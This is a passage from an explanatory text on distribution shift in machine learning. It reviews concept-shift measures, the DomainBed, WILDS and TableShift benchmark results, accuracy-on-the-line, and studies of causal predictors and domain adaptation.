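All these comparisons need people with similar inputs in both populations. The usual measures of concept shift average the difference between the two populations' input-outcome relations over one population's inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that these measures can take any value when the two populations have no people with similar inputs. Collecting data on more people from the same two populations would not solve this problem.

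Chen and Xia propose a measure that is always defined. They pair people from the two populations so that the paired inputs are as close as possible overall, with a small adjustment that makes the pairing unique. The measure is the average difference between the paired people's outcomes, which an analyst can estimate from samples with known outcomes. Chen and Xia use it to derive a limit on the deployment error.

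However, the new measure can be large even when the relation is the same in both populations. In the x² example, we can pair each athlete with a member of the public whose x is 2 units lower. An athlete at x = 3 has an outcome of 9, and the matched person at x = 1 has an outcome of 1. The average difference over all the pairs is about 8, although the outcome is x² for everybody. When the populations are far apart, a large value can therefore mean that the relation differs, or only that the people in each pair have quite different values of x.

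The heights of basketball players and the public overlap only in a narrow range. With the illustrative figures used earlier, Cai and colleagues' shared mix would centre on about 187 cm, which is taller than 94% of men and shorter than 93% of players. A researcher could compare players and other men of that height to see whether height has the same relation to, say, knee injuries in both groups. But players of that height would be an unusual group because of how clubs select players. The comparison would also provide almost no information about men of 165 cm. Predictions for them have to rely on an assumed form for the relation or on injury records from such men.

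## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

An analyst who doesn't know what has changed between two populations can still try a method designed for new populations. In most large comparisons where researchers tuned both with equal care, these methods haven't done better than ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data. Defenders of the specialised methods reply that these comparisons include few of the shifts the methods are meant for, and they can point to conditions under which the gains are clear.

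### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It has seven collections of images, each from several sources. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each network on all but one of a collection's sources and measured its accuracy on the remaining source.

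They compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM, group DRO, DANN and CORAL. For each method they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The table shows average accuracy in the left-out populations, in per cent:

| Chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary training, all collections | IRM, all collections | Best specialised method, all collections | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
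|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training populations | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training population in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test population | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever rule they used. MMD, like CORAL, is an alignment method.

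With the first rule, ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was mainly because they used a larger network, altered the training images at random and tuned the settings carefully. They add that their result doesn't refute the earlier work, since other methods might improve with the same techniques. DomainBed has since grown to 14 methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed's main finding is that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent testing.

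### How the choice of settings decides the result

The last two columns of the table show results on the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce IRM. IRM did no better than ordinary training under the first rule, but beat it by about 12 points under the third. The networks were the same under both rules, and only the choice among them differed.

Choosing a network by its accuracy on held-out training images fails here because a misleading input improves accuracy in the training populations. When the reversed population is left out of training, a network that relies on colour classifies about 85% of held-out training images correctly, compared with about 75% for one that relies on shape. An analyst who picks the network with the higher accuracy gets one that is right only 10% of the time in the test population. The same analyst would reject the settings that make IRM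 ignore colour, because they lower accuracy on the held-out training images.

The second rule doesn't solve the problem. If there are two training populations and the analyst leaves one out, only one remains, and IRM has nothing to compare it with. Colour also works well in the population left out. (The accuracies in the table are averages over three versions, in which each population serves as the test population once, so they aren't comparable with the 67% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the reversed population alone.)

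The third rule uses outcomes from the test population, which domain generalisation assumes are unavailable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore don't accept it as valid for comparing methods. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. But a hospital that has recorded outcomes for some of its own patients could legitimately use the third rule.

Even then, most of the benefit would depend on the type of shift. On the other six collections, IRM averages 1.8 points below ordinary training under the third rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the source in those collections changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct. DomainBed therefore mostly tests methods on shifts in the inputs.

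*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also raises the concern that the usual definition of the task doesn't address pretraining. For five of the collections, the DomainBed networks had been pretrained on other photographs. If those photographs resembled the test images, the test population was not entirely new to the networks.

### Hospitals, regions and users in WILDS

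In 2021 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a set of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The table shows their results for four of them, in per cent:

| Task | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | The worst region, in later years | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
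| Predict star ratings from reviews | New users, at the 10th percentile of accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Detect toxic comments | The worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Ordinary training correctly classified about 93% of the held-out tissue images from the training hospitals, but its accuracy was more than 20 points lower on images from the new hospital. None of the three specialised methods recovered any of this loss. The comparison between methods on this task is imprecise, because the accuracy of ordinary training varied between random starting points with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

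The toxic comments are different because the test groups also appear in training, with labels. Group DRO is designed for this situation, and it gains 14 points. Balancing the groups might have done nearly as well, as it did with the celebrity photographs.

Koh and colleagues gave the methods no data from the deployment populations. In a later extension, Sagawa and colleagues added unlabelled examples, including some from the deployment populations, to eight of the datasets. Methods that use such examples, including DANN and CORAL, had only limited success in beating ordinary training on the labelled data.

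### TableShift

Most predictions about people start from tabular data on their characteristics. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, by Josh Gardner and colleagues, compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no outcomes in health, finance, education, social policy and voting. The table shows how much accuracy fell in the new population for some of these outcomes. Each figure is for the best of the ordinary models that combine many small decision trees, which remain hard to beat on this kind of data.

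| Outcome | Populations differ in | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

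The median loss over all 15 tasks is 5.1 points. This probably overstates the typical loss, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which good ordinary models lost a statistically significant amount.

No specialised method consistently beat the ordinary models. On the ten tasks with more than one training population, the methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller drops in accuracy, but only because they were less accurate to begin with. A model that falls from 76% to 74% drops less than one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it is a worse choice because it is still less accurate after the shift. Gardner and colleagues chose every model's settings by its accuracy on held-out people from the training populations, a limitation the study shares with DomainBed's first rule.

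Accuracy fell more where the rate of the outcome had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Some of this is arithmetic, because if the share of people without the outcome falls from 80% in the training population to 60% in the new one, the accuracy of a model that predicts "no" for everyone drops 20 percentage points. But methods designed for these changes didn't remove the losses, and often made accuracy worse in both populations.

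Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the loss and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. Liu and colleagues found that a changed relation between inputs and outcome accounts for most of the loss in most of their pairs. These results seem to conflict but may be compatible, because a change in that relation usually also changes the overall rate of the outcome, and Gardner and colleagues did not set out to separate the two.

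### Accuracy on the line

Across TableShift's tasks and methods, accuracy in the training population correlated with accuracy in the new population at 0.81. Part of this correlation arises because some outcomes are easier to predict than others in both populations, and that part doesn't help in choosing a model for a particular task.

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported a stronger pattern within single tasks. They plotted the accuracy of many image classifiers in the training population against their accuracy in a new one, after converting each accuracy to a z-score to spread out values near 100%. On several datasets the points lay close to a straight line, whatever the model type or training method. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a developer can improve accuracy in the new population by improving accuracy in the training population.

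The line also provides a fairer measure of a method that claims to help with shift. Rohan Taori and colleagues had proposed this measure in 2020:

effective robustness = accuracy in the new population − accuracy the line predicts from accuracy at home

For example, suppose that ordinary models lose accuracy according to

new accuracy = 1.1 × home accuracy − 18

in percentage points. An ordinary model with 80% at home then gets 70% in the new population. A specialised model with 76% at home would be expected to get 65.6%. If it gets 68%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points, although a user in the new population would still be better off with the ordinary model.

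Many of the robust methods in TableShift are about as accurate as ordinary models in the new populations but less accurate in the training population. On a plot of the two accuracies, these methods form a line parallel to that of the ordinary models. CLIP is a more useful case, because it was far more accurate on sketches than an ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

### Where the line breaks down

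Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern that networks with higher accuracy in the training population also have higher accuracy in the new one. On the WILDS tissue slides, for example, networks with similar accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely at the new hospital. In 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues showed that the relationship can even reverse on real data, so that the networks with the highest accuracy in the training population do worse in the new one. In Liu and colleagues' data on people, accuracy in the training population was a poor guide to accuracy in deployment whenever the relation between inputs and outcome had changed.

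A clean line can also hide a group for which it slopes downwards. Suppose a new hospital has two kinds of patient:

| | Accuracy at home | 80% of new patients | Other 20% | All new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| Model B | 90% | 87% | 40% | 77.6% |

Model B is better at the training hospital and better overall at the new hospital, but much worse for a fifth of the patients. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches test sets for such groups. In widely used benchmarks, it found sets of examples, sometimes more than half of the test data, on which models that were more accurate on data like their training data tended to be less accurate. Searching any noisy data for this pattern will turn up some examples by chance, so the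 finding matters more if the examples have something recognisable in common, and the researchers report that they do.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and colleagues, argues that ordinary training does well on popular benchmarks because their test populations contain no harmful change in the misleading correlations. If so, a benchmark where models' accuracies on the training and test populations fall along a clean line does not test the problem that IRM and similar methods are meant to solve.

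The earlier example with a symptom and a marking on the image shows how this can happen. The model from ordinary training relies partly on the marking, but at any new hospital where the marking agrees with the diagnosis in more than about 66% of patients, it still has a lower mean squared error than a model that uses the symptom alone. If the marking agreed with the diagnosis in 70% of patients at a benchmark's test hospital, ordinary training would score better even though its model relied on the marking.

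Other evidence supports this. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that the makers of NICO++, a 2022 image benchmark, measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that those datasets covered only a narrow range. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets is enough, but that in some critical situations it isn't. None of this shows how often harmful reversals occur in practice. If they are rare, ordinary training will usually be the right choice, even though the benchmarks are a poor test of the alternatives.

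### Testing causal predictors

If causes have the same effects everywhere, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should transfer better than one that uses every input. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 outcomes, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted the inputs for each outcome into groups, using published research and medical advice. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 inputs as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They classed another 13, such as obesity and diet, as "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them or because their effect on diabetes is uncertain. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

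They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of inputs. On all 16 outcomes, models with every input were at least as accurate as the causal models in both the training and the new populations, allowing for sampling error. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy between populations on every outcome except death in hospital, where the causal model avoided a loss by predicting the more common outcome for nearly everyone. On seven outcomes, the causal models lost significantly more.

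This is partly because the strict causal sets left out so many inputs. For death in hospital they contained 5 of 7,491, and on seven of the 16 outcomes the causal models did little more than predict the majority class. The wider, arguably causal sets are a fairer test. On 15 outcomes, models using these sets lost about as much accuracy between populations as models using all inputs, and they were no more accurate overall. Five outcomes had inputs that were clearly effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new population for all five.

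On the eight outcomes with enough training populations, IRM and four related methods that search for stable relations never outperformed ordinary models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction, which also searches for stable relations, found causes for only one of the six outcomes on which Nastl and Hardt tried it.

They also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the inputs could have produced the result, by removing or adding one input at a time and by trying 500 random sets of inputs for each outcome. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting students' answers, where leaving out the skill that a question tested improved accuracy at new schools, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

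Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory. It guarantees the best performance under the worst change in the inputs, but only if the data include every direct cause. They doubt that real tabular data meet the theory's conditions. They note that social scientists have long known an effect can differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

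### How much a non-causal link has to change

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test had not used stable causes. They examined three of the outcomes where models using all inputs had the largest advantage. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race when predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations. For many non-causal inputs, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that the inputs were wrongly classified or that unrecorded variables affected them.

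A third possibility is that the outcome's relation to a single cause changes because the populations differ in the other causes. The theory implies only that the outcome's relation to all its causes together stays the same.

Machlanski and colleagues also generated artificial data in which causal predictors do win. The outcome follows

y = ax + s × (b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for several others and s sets the strength and direction of their link to the outcome. They trained with s = 1 and tested with s = 1 and s = −1. If x and r are unrelated, and both the noise and b·r have a variance of 1, the mean squared errors with unlimited training data are:

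| s in the new population | All inputs | Causal input only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The model with all inputs is better as long as the other inputs keep more than half of their original link to the outcome. This fits Nastl and Hardt's simulations, in which causal inputs performed better only after a strong shift. However, the artificial data are an odd illustration of causality, because the equation produces y from both x and r. They show that unstable inputs do harm, but not that causal inputs are the stable ones.

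The reply explains the result but does not make causal selection easier to use. If researchers who consulted the medical literature picked unstable inputs, a hospital following the same procedure may too. Machlanski and colleagues themselves say that the role of causality is not limited to choosing inputs, and that an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, can be a stable and useful predictor.

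### Where the gains are clear

Specialised methods help most when the groups in question are present and labelled in the training data and a misleading correlation separates them. In 2023 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with known subgroups. The methods improved accuracy for the worst-performing subgroup when the problem was a misleading correlation or a rare outcome, but not when a kind of person was rare or missing in the training data.

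Knowing how the populations will differ can also help. In 2023, Irena Gao and colleagues randomly varied the stain colours of tissue slides during training, because hospitals stain slides differently. They made similar alterations to two datasets of wildlife recordings and images, and otherwise used ordinary training. Accuracy or a related score in new populations rose by 3 to 15 points.

Combining several networks, or averaging one network's parameters over the course of training, is another reliable way to improve on ordinary training, and it requires no information about the populations. Vuong and colleagues report that either technique beats ordinary training by a wide margin, while alignment and invariance methods don't do so consistently. In 2021 Junbum Cha and colleagues found that averaging parameters raised accuracy by about 3 points on five of DomainBed's collections.

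Some defenders argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for methods meant to prevent disasters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a causal method that was only competitive on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst population. The method also did better when the researchers chose its settings using a test of statistical independence instead of held-out accuracy. These results come from the method's inventors, but they fit DomainBed's findings about choosing settings.

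The case for causal knowledge is stronger when a hospital has outcome data for a few of its own patients. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer model moving to patients with a different range of skin tones. One symptom's appearance depends on skin tone, so the analyst excludes it. Nobody knows whether the other symptom has changed, so the analyst fits two models to the large training sample, one using only the causes of the cancer and one that adds this symptom, and uses the local patients to choose between them.

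Their procedure first fits a model to half of the local data and discards any candidate whose predictions differ from that model's by more than sampling error would explain. If no candidate is left, the hospital uses the local model, so it does little worse than if it had ignored the training population. Otherwise the procedure uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates, drops those that are far from the combination, and repeats this until nothing changes.

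For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about

log(number of candidates) / number of local patients

and if the training sample is large and the inputs have not shifted too far. Choosing among two candidates therefore takes far fewer patients than estimating dozens of coefficients from scratch. If the gap between the candidates is half as large, the procedure needs about twice as many patients, while simply picking the candidate with the lowest local error can need four times as many.

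Large shifts make the candidates' errors differ more, so causal knowledge is most useful when the populations are far apart. When the gap is smaller than the formula requires, no procedure can reliably identify the better candidate, even with unlimited data from the training population.
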